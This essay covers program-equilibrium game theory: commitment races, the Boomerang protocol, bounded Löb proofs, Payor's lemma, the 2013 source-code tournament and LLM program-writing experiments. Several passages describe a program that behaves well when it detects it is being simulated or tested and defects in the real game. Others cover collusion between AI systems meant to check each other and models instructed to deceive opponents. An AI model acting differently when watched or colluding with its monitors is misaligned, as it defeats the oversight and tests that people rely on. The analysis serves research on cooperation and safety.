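### Moving second by understanding sooner

Logical time is the order in which agents work out facts about each other. An agent can move second in logical time by thinking faster. Suppose Row and Column both start thinking at noon about how to divide something between them. Row takes an hour to choose its policy and doesn't consider Column while doing so. By half past twelve, Column has worked out that Row will demand 60%. If Column makes the best reply, it settles for 40% at 12:31. Column then commits 29 minutes before Row by the clock, but it moves second in logical time because it is responding to Row's demand.

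Column's speed is a disadvantage here. A slower Column might have committed to its own demand before it understood Row, though the two demands might then have clashed.

FairBot's rule is fixed before it starts to search, but its owner can have this problem. While deciding what to submit, the owner may learn that the other player has settled on a program that rewards only those who give way. If the owner then submits the best reply to that program, the owner has moved second.

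### Would refusing to reward bullies end the race?

In Dai's original example, the other agent accepts the unfair deal because accepting is its best option once it has received the proof. A reader immediately objected that this assumes causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes and treats everything already settled as given. The reader expected two selfish agents following this theory to sabotage each other if both could commit, and saw this as a reason to reject the theory. Yudkowsky added that Dai's conclusion wouldn't hold if the first agent already knew that most AIs would "suicidally" refuse an unfair agreement.

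Dai asked what should replace causal decision theory. One suggestion, close to his own updateless theory, was that an agent should decide as if it had not yet learned anything about its situation. He answered that an agent can't gain much by claiming to decide this way, because others shouldn't believe the claim without proof. The agent would benefit from being believed whether or not the claim was true.

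Yudkowsky's later proposal, to accept unfair offers rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them, uses the same idea as his 2009 remark. How well refusal deters bullies depends on how many agents refuse. With the earlier payoffs for Chicken, DefectBot gets 3 against SoftBot, which gives way, and 0 against FairBot, which doesn't. FairBot gets 2 against either. If a share q of opponents are FairBots and the rest are SoftBots, DefectBot averages 3(1 − q), so it does better than FairBot only if q is less than one third.

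Kokotajlo agrees that incentives reverse in this way. An agent that expects to meet mostly consequentialists, in his narrow sense, has a strong reason to commit to aggressive demands. If many of the others have defences against exploitation, the same demands waste resources, start fights, and could lead those agents to gang up on the aggressor. He also thinks that real agents rarely start out as pure consequentialists, because evolution and culture have usually given them some of these defences.

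He suggests that a designer might add one by having the agent check each plan it considers with a classifier, which judges whether the plan would amount to being exploited. The agent would reject any plan that scores too high. An opponent that can simulate the agent in detail might search for an exploitative deal that passes the check. The classifier could count any deal found this way as exploitation too, but this helps only if the agent knows that the opponent can simulate it in such detail.

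Another participant in the exchange doubted that this would be robust. The classifier protects an agent from opponents that stop making demands when demands don't work. But an opponent can reason that compromising to avoid conflict will weaken its bargaining power, and so adopt its own firm rule against compromising. This isn't stupid, because the rule may have looked beneficial when the opponent adopted it. The opponent may also avoid revising the beliefs behind the rule, for fear of losing its advantage. On this view, the fair agent's strategy depends on assumptions about its opponents just as the bully's does.

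Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He pointed out that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited through them, since exploitation means the exploiter benefits. But such an agent can still suffer badly if others carry out their threats anyway, and if enough of them do, refusing may do it more harm than good. He suspected that various asymmetries favour fair agents, but not strongly enough for him to consider the problem solved, and he still ranked it among his main priorities.

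Dai wasn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory, or that it would look like Yudkowsky's if it did. He thought everyone might try to win the races by making the best commitments they could as quickly as possible, or that there might be a messy mixture of racing and trading.

They also disagreed about how well people handle threats, which matters if AI systems learn from people or defer to them. Dai noted that governments often negotiate with terrorists and that many people submit to empty threats. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. Dai answered that someone who exploits people has to keep them alive and reasonably content, but an exploiter that can threaten a whole civilisation could demand that it build an AI system to serve the exploiter and then hand over control. Kokotajlo's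 comparison also depends on governments to suppress the threats, and two agents in a commitment race may have no authority above them.

### Updatelessness and unwelcome information

Commitment races may be a problem even for updateless agents, which don't change their policies when they learn that somebody else has committed. In 2024, a commenter on Martín Soto's post about updatelessness hoped that such agents could coordinate through logical handshakes. Soto replied that commitment races could prevent this. To check that the others will do their part, an agent has to think more about them, and depending on its beliefs, it may expect to lose bargaining power by doing so.

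The commenter described such an agent as one for which information is hazardous, and proposed two design rules. An agent should never be willing to pay to remain ignorant of something true, and other sensible agents should benefit from learning more about it. In Chicken, the agent would first try to agree on a fair coin toss to decide who swerves. If it then learned that its opponent always goes straight, it would go straight too, often enough to make the opponent regret committing. Learning about a commitment doesn't force anyone to swerve, and the agent might also be a simulation that its opponent is running to see how it would react. In that case, its willingness to crash could persuade the real opponent not to commit.

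Soto shared some of these intuitions but doubted that they settled the matter. Once the agent knows that the other driver will go straight, crashing makes sense only if the agent values fairness for its own sake or cares about what would have happened in other circumstances. An opponent could also respond to the policy in a way the agent didn't intend, for example by punishing agents whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own. Whether the opponent does so depends on what it believed when it chose its own policy.

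He also argued that the first design rule is too strict. An agent that is never worse off for having information never gains from being able to commit in advance. Soto thought that only a completely updateless agent meets this standard, and that complete updatelessness is a bad idea. In a complicated world, such an agent's initial beliefs leave out a great deal, especially about other agents, and Soto expected them to become inadequate long before the agent knew enough to commit to anything forever.

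The commenter answered that an updateless agent can choose a policy of learning from experience whenever that looks best, so it should do at least as well as an ordinary agent. This is correct as judged by the agent's initial beliefs, but it doesn't help if those beliefs are badly wrong. In the commenter's own example, some initial beliefs lead an agent to draw the opposite of the usual lesson from experience, so each observation moves it further from the truth.

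Soto accepted that many real agents might start with beliefs that made it safe for them to think about each other, and that logical handshakes would then work. He disputed only that a suitable decision theory guarantees this whatever the agents believe. The example of the two updateless drivers who both go straight shows why such a guarantee is hard to find. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves the broader dispute aside and treats the decision to become updateless as a commitment, so updatelessness can't remove the question of when to commit.

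### A delay before commitments bind

If agents commit too hastily, a referee could give them time to reconsider. A protocol called Boomerang does this for any shared system that records commitments, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body. In terms of Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gets one chance to catch it when it flies back. The protocol has three basic rules:

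1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period after its publication, and the agent can still withdraw it.
2. Before the period ends, the agent sends in its final decision in a scrambled form, called a hash, which fixes the decision without revealing it. The agent reveals the decision only after the period has ended. Anyone who learns it earlier can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own tentative period ends later.

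The Boomerang proposal illustrates the protocol with a harsher version of Chicken. A crash costs each driver 100, swerving costs 20, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10. Alice commits to going straight one second after the start. A second later, Bob, who hasn't seen her commitment, also commits to going straight. Without Boomerang, they would crash. Under Boomerang, both have about a minute to notice the conflict. Because Bob committed second, only he can submit a conditional decision, and he chooses to withdraw if Alice doesn't. Alice keeps her commitment and gains 10, while Bob swerves and loses 20.

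Bob's conditional decision is at least as good for him as going straight whatever Alice does. If Alice withdraws, he gains 10 with either decision, and if she doesn't, the conditional decision loses him 20 instead of 100. An unconditional decision could help him only by getting Alice to withdraw, and she can't see it in time.

A fourth rule lets the drivers improve on this outcome. An agent that commits later may let an earlier agent's commitment depend on its own, though the earlier agent can refuse. Bob offers to stop his car, publicly declare that Alice is the braver driver, and pay her 1 if she withdraws her commitment. If she accepts, Alice gains 11 and Bob loses only 1.

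Boomerang can therefore prevent a crash when two agents commit in haste, but Alice still gains from being one second faster. This is deliberate, because the protocol is meant to confine the race to a single moment at the beginning, so that speed gives no advantage afterwards. Agents that foresee the protocol would still want to publish their first demand as early as possible.

The author sees adoption as the hardest part. Agents that prefer binding commitments could make them elsewhere. The others would have to penalise this, but each would rather leave that burden to somebody else. An agent that was second might also refuse to back down, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Or it could announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable proxy to submit the scrambled version. The others would then believe the announcement but lack the information needed to cancel the commitment.

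Readable source code creates much the same loophole without a proxy. If Alice can read Bob's program, she may be able to work out that it will never withdraw, even though she can't unscramble his decision. The protocol depends on agents keeping their intentions secret until the deadline, which conflicts with FairBot's reliance on proofs about what its opponent will do.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that attempts to make AI systems more careful about committing could delay commitments that reduce the damage of conflict. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats toward something less valuable, such as an empty shed instead of a full warehouse, arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that a threat carried out would destroy only the shed, has less reason to keep them moderate. Boomerang delays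 all commitments equally and so preserves their order, but general advice to wait might change it.

### Conditional disclosure

In some negotiations, the side that reveals information first is at a disadvantage. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept $14,000. If the buyer reveals their limit first, the seller can ask for nearly $20,000. If the seller goes first, the buyer can offer little more than $14,000. Both may therefore keep their limits secret and fail to reach a deal.

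DiGiovanni and Clifton studied programs that disclose private information conditionally. For example, the buyer's program could reveal the buyer's limit only to a program that will reveal the seller's limit in return and then agree to the price halfway between them, here $17,000. Neither side has to reveal its limit first. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that such programs can reach efficient outcomes under suitable conditions, but the players in their model choose their programs simultaneously. If the seller could fix a program first, that program might reveal the seller's limit only to buyers committed to paying more than the halfway price.

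### Committing before looking

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) suggests reversing the usual order, so that agents commit before they examine each other. It describes a hypothetical civilisation that simulates a hostile AI out of curiosity. The simulated AI announces that others like it exist elsewhere, and that they will simulate the civilisation and torture it unless it obeys. The civilisation is vulnerable because it ran the simulation before committing never to yield. If it had committed first, the AIs would gain nothing by threatening it.

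The post also disputes that agents have to hurry. An agent has to finish its commitment before it reads anyone else's and before its own reasoning takes too much computation for others to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, and the agent can postpone the first for as long as it can avoid reading other agents' commitments.

If both sides commit without looking, their demands may clash, so the post adds a rule to limit the damage. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over. It then destroys a further half a point for every point by which it falls short of its own demand. If two agents each demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with a share x that satisfies

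x = 49 − ½(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. The agents lose 6% of the pie between them instead of all of it. Applying the rule to other demands by Row, with Column still demanding 51%, gives these results:

| Row demands | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 51% |
| 51% | 47% | 47% |
| 60% | 38% | 29% |
| 70% | 28% | 9% |

Row loses a point for every point it demands above 49. Without the further punishment, Row would get 49% however much it demanded, so it could ask for 70% in the hope of meeting an opponent who wanted only 30%. The rule is similar in spirit to Yudkowsky's graded concessions. If both sides demanded 60%, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, each would get 20%. Large clashes still cause severe losses, and the post's proposal relies on intelligent agents guessing each other's demands well enough to avoid them.

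The proposal also requires agents to think carefully about what to commit to without imagining each other too accurately. On 13 April, the author acknowledged that this might be difficult and gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns very simple agents that make one demand and never respond to anything, which the post compares to rocks with an ultimatum. The author had argued that such agents don't matter, because either they are as powerless as real rocks or something more intelligent made them, in which case the negotiation is with their maker. But an agent committed to never yielding could make an exception for any agent that turned itself into a rock before learning of the exception. Such rocks can't have been created in response to the exception, so adding it encourages nobody to become a rock and avoids a damaging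 fight. If agents generally add this exception, however, becoming a rock early, before learning of it, is a winning strategy, and the commitment race returns.

A commenter had given a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even if the rock can no longer respond. If unfair agents often turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, others would suspect all rocks and refuse them, and the trick would stop working. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* came to accept that this might be the better explanation, but became less certain that the races would end fairly at all.

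For the commenter's explanation to work, an agent deciding whether to become a rock must predict that others will refuse, although it may be far too simple to simulate them. The author tentatively answered that a complicated mind might decide whether to refuse with a fairly simple algorithm, which a much simpler agent could predict.

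## Limited computation and imperfect reading of code

The results on FairBot assume that programs can search for proofs of any length and read each other's code perfectly. Real programs have limited time and often have only partial information about how an opponent works. FairBots that limit proof length can still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but nobody has shown how high it must be. Imperfect reading is a more serious problem, because a player can exploit whatever the other player's program fails to detect.

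### Why a cut-off search seems bound to fail

Let FairBotₖ be a FairBot that searches only for proofs of up to k characters. If k is 10, it finds no proof, so two copies defect against each other. It isn't obvious that a larger k would help. To prove that the other will cooperate, each program must prove that the other's search for a proof of up to k characters succeeds. That proof might need more than k characters, in which case both searches would fail.

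Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee that a limited search will find a proof, because the theorem's own proof doesn't account for length. One step turns a proof of P into a proof that P is provable, which may be much longer. An unlimited search would still find the longer proof, but a limited one could miss it.

### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

Andrew Critch solved this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* by keeping track of how long each step is. Write □[n]P for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a whole number k. The theorem is:

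If it is provable that □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a number k̂ such that p(k) is provable for every k greater than k̂.

The theorem has two main conditions:

- The proof system must be able to describe any computation, write a number k in roughly log k symbols (as binary notation does), and let a proof define abbreviations. Peano Arithmetic with these conveniences added would do.
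- The limit f(k) must be computable and grow fast enough. Let E(n) be the number of characters needed to prove, inside the system, that a given proof of n characters exists. Then f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of log k, even after E has expanded it.

Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, so that f(k) only has to outgrow log k.

The theorem works because a single proof of fixed length covers all large values of k. Adapting it to a particular k takes one more line that states k. If k is a million, it takes only 20 binary digits to write, while FairBotₖ can search proofs of up to a million characters. For large enough k, the adapted proof is therefore shorter than the limit.

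For two copies of FairBotₖ, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate. Their code makes them cooperate if this statement has a proof of at most k characters, so □[k]p(k) → p(k). The theorem applies with f(k) = k, so they cooperate whenever k is above k̂.

Critch also proved a version for programs with different code and different limits. It covers any program that cooperates when it finds a proof, at most k + G(ℓ) characters long, that its opponent will cooperate, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. G(ℓ) must grow fast enough. If E(n) is proportional to n, 7ℓ² is sufficient, which allows seven million extra characters for an opponent whose code has 1,000. For any two such programs, there is a threshold, and they cooperate if both their limits are above it, even if the limits differ.

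### What the theorem leaves open about cost

Critch gives no number for either threshold, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a limit of a million characters would be enough. The theorem also shows only that a proof exists, and finding one can be much harder. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, so a program can't try them all. A cleverer search might be far faster, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

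In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved how matches between limited programs would end, without running them, because the programs' proof searches would be impractical. They wrote their own proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months.

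Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD, the program that defects only if it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CUPOD. In the proof system they use, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. If both programs have the same limit on proof length, their searches therefore succeed or fail together, and they make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the shared limit is. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome.

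Proving that a search will fail remains a problem because the proof can take more characters than the search itself allows. Consider a program that searches for a proof of up to k characters that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. In a sound system no such proof can exist, because finding it would make the program cooperate. The search therefore fails and the program defects. If a failed search always had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would also be a short proof that this program defects, and the search would have found it.

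The original version of PrudentBot uses PA+1 to prove that FairBot's search against DefectBot fails. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a limited program can only be given a larger limit instead, and that how much larger is an open question about the lengths of consistency proofs. The same question leaves some very simple matches undecided. For example, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent's text is CUPOD's always cooperates with FairBot, but nobody knows whether FairBot can prove this within the same limit.

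### Payor's constructions without Löb's theorem

In 2023 James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation, which *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* puts at about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. It relies on a result now known as Payor's lemma: if PA proves x ↔ □(□x → x), then PA proves x. The proof is as follows:

1. x → (□x → x), since if x is true, "if □x then x" is true too.
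2. □x → □(□x → x). Line 1 is provable, so a proof of x gives a proof of □x → x.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption about x.
4. □(□x → x), because line 3 is provable.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

To use the lemma, let x be the statement that both players cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates if and only if it proves □x → x, that is, "if there is a proof that we both cooperate, we both cooperate". Then x has the form the lemma requires, so both programs cooperate. They are also unexploitable, although showing this does use Löb's theorem. If PA proves □x → x, then it proves x, so the opponent cooperates.

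Payor followed this with five related constructions in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. In the simplest, Alice uses CIMCIC's rule, cooperating if and only if she proves "if I cooperate, Bob cooperates", and Bob uses FairBot's, cooperating if and only if he proves that Alice cooperates. If Alice cooperates, she has found her proof, and PA can prove that this proof exists. Bob can therefore prove that she cooperates, so he cooperates too. This reasoning is a proof of "if Alice cooperates, Bob cooperates", which is the proof Alice needs, so both cooperate.

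The argument works only if Bob can verify every reason Alice might have for cooperating. Otherwise, the conditional may not be provable. To avoid this, Payor introduced a statement X, called a loop-cutter. Let A be a statement that is true if it is provable, such as "both players cooperate", and define X by X ↔ □(X → A). If X holds, PA proves X. By the definition of X, PA also proves X → A, so it proves A, and A is then true. This argument is itself a proof of X → A, so X holds, and therefore A does too.

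The loop-cutter is closer to Löb's theorem than it looks. If Ψ stands for X → A, then X is □Ψ, and Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → A, the central sentence in Löb's proof. Payor later noted that his constructions might be closer to simply using the theorem than he had first thought.

These constructions don't yet reduce the computation needed for cooperation, because they assume that proofs can be any size, but they may have another advantage. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because small differences in the strength of the players' theories can prevent it, and because it works poorly under uncertainty. Payor's lemma looks easier to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

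### Cooperating a little and otherwise simulating

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld describes a program that uses no proofs, usually called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

The ε chance of cooperating at once keeps the programs from simulating each other forever. Suppose ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program. Row's program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise, it runs Column's program, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs Row's, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% after 100 runs and approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates and every program further out copies that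 move, so Row's program cooperates. The same reasoning applies to Column's.

Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program can be exploited slightly, because it sometimes cooperates without checking its opponent. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain longer.

| ε | Average runs in the chain against a copy | Its payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
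| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Two copies are still in equilibrium if ε is below one half, because an opponent that cooperates with probability p then gets an average of 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is highest when p = 1. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program game, the simulation takes the place of the previous round.

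The simulating program also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. It either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, there is also a proof that the simulating program does. FairBot cooperates if it finds this second proof, which exists by Löb's theorem, provided FairBot's proof-search limit is high enough.

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof, but note that this program doesn't generally work with three or more players. This is probably because, with three players, each program may have to run two others. With ε at 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of runs can grow without end. A program that runs its opponent twice has the same problem with only two players. Cooper and colleagues designed simulation-based programs that reach a much wider range of outcomes, but these programs need a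 shared source of random numbers to reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

### Legibility and disguise

Players who face FairBot have a reason to submit code that is easy to analyse, but some honest cooperators cannot. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

A player can't disguise a defecting program from an opponent that relies on a sound proof, because the proof covers what the program does. Disguise works if the opponent relies on tests or superficial features, or if the code it reads isn't the code that will run. For example, a program that can detect when it is being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. ε-grounded FairBot would copy the simulated cooperation and get a payoff of 0.

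Before a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, one participant suggested testing an opponent by making two scrambled copies that behaved identically to it and running them against each other. If the copies failed to cooperate, the opponent was probably comparing source code and might not deserve trust. The participant conceded that an opponent could use a more complicated signal that survived the scrambling.

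Duclaux and colleagues describe when players' ability to disguise their programs rules out cooperation. In their model, a program receives only partial information about its opponent. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player wants. If both players can do this, pure program equilibria can produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

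Testing a program on selected inputs doesn't establish how it will behave on others. A program can behave well in every test and differently in the real interaction if it can distinguish the two.

### How much reading is enough?

LaVictoire and colleagues' proofs did not show whether cooperation would decline gradually as programs became harder to read. Duclaux and colleagues explored this with eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Each program receives a signal that removes some fraction of its uncertainty about which program it faces. It cooperates if, given the signal, its opponent is likely enough to be a program it would cooperate with.

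In this model, cooperation breaks down abruptly as uncertainty increases. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals described behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection if 47% of the uncertainty was removed. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed 14% of the uncertainty removed, or 7% if the signals compared code, while programs that required certainty needed perfect information.

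The exact pattern depends partly on whether proofs that a search fails can fit within the limit, which is an open question. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that they can't. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The eight programs are also a small sample that the researchers chose themselves.

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. A designer who wants to prevent this collusion might make it harder for the systems to read each other's code.

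### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran the LessWrong tournament in the summer of 2013. Each entrant submitted a function, written in the programming language Scheme, that received its opponent's code and had ten seconds to return a move. Every program played one round against every other, with the same payoffs as in the earlier sections. If a program returned no valid move, it got the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The entrant with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

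Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reported that the top three of the 21 entries, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner was biased toward defecting. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40.

Much of the ranking was luck. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26. A reader ran the tournament another 100 times, and the original winner dropped to third with an average of 34.95. A program by an entrant called Quinn had the best average, 37.08. It cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against every other program. The second-place program was meant to mimic its opponent after an additional check, but in practice it always defected.

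Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. The delay lowered a rival's score without raising Quinn's own, which mattered because only the highest total won the prize. Another program decided whether to cooperate by looking for words such as "quine" and "eval" in its opponent's code. It cooperated with the failed mimic because the mimic's code contained "quine".

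One reader concluded that the entrants who wrote elaborate programs had prepared for other elaborate programs and neglected the simple ones they mostly met. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about whether FairBot would do well among capable opponents. It does show that access to source code isn't enough to produce cooperation if most players can't use it well.

### Language models as readers and writers

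Language models can read and write code far more quickly than the 2013 entrants could. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Replacing all the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84.2%. Models made more mistakes with strategies that used randomness.

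This level of accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates when it predicts that its opponent will, and its predictions are correct with probability a for cooperators and defectors alike. With the payoffs used here, a cooperating opponent averages 2a and a defecting one averages 3 − 2a, so cooperation pays better if a is above 75%. At 84.2%, the averages are about 1.68 and 1.32. But this assumes that mistakes are random. A player who can find a defecting program that the model always mistakes for a cooperator will get 3 each time. The test was also easier than FairBot's task, since each strategy faced a fixed opponent that always cooperated.

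In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each match had ten stages. At every stage after the first, both copies received the program their opponent had just used and wrote a new one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new programs then played ten rounds. Some copies had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

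In another language model's classification of the programs, the models instructed to deceive attempted exploitation most often and were the main users of feints. They didn't substantially outscore their opponents, though both they and the ordinary score-maximisers moderately exploited the honest models. In a simulation where higher-scoring types became more common, the ordinary score-maximisers took over in the coin game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either the honest or the deceptive type could become dominant, depending on the starting population.

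The programs relied on reading their opponents' code mainly in the first stage. The models then adapted between stages, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simpler programs similar to tit for tat. Any cooperation could therefore have come from repetition, as in ordinary repeated games, rather than from readable code.

These experiments test whether agents can recognise a conditional commitment and respond to it, but they reveal little about commitment races because neither let one player publish a permanent program before the other chose. The 2013 entrants submitted their programs without seeing each other's, and Kimi K2's programs bound it for only one stage. A more direct test would use Chicken or a bargaining game, let the players decide when to publish, and measure whether they publish sooner when their opponents can read their code.
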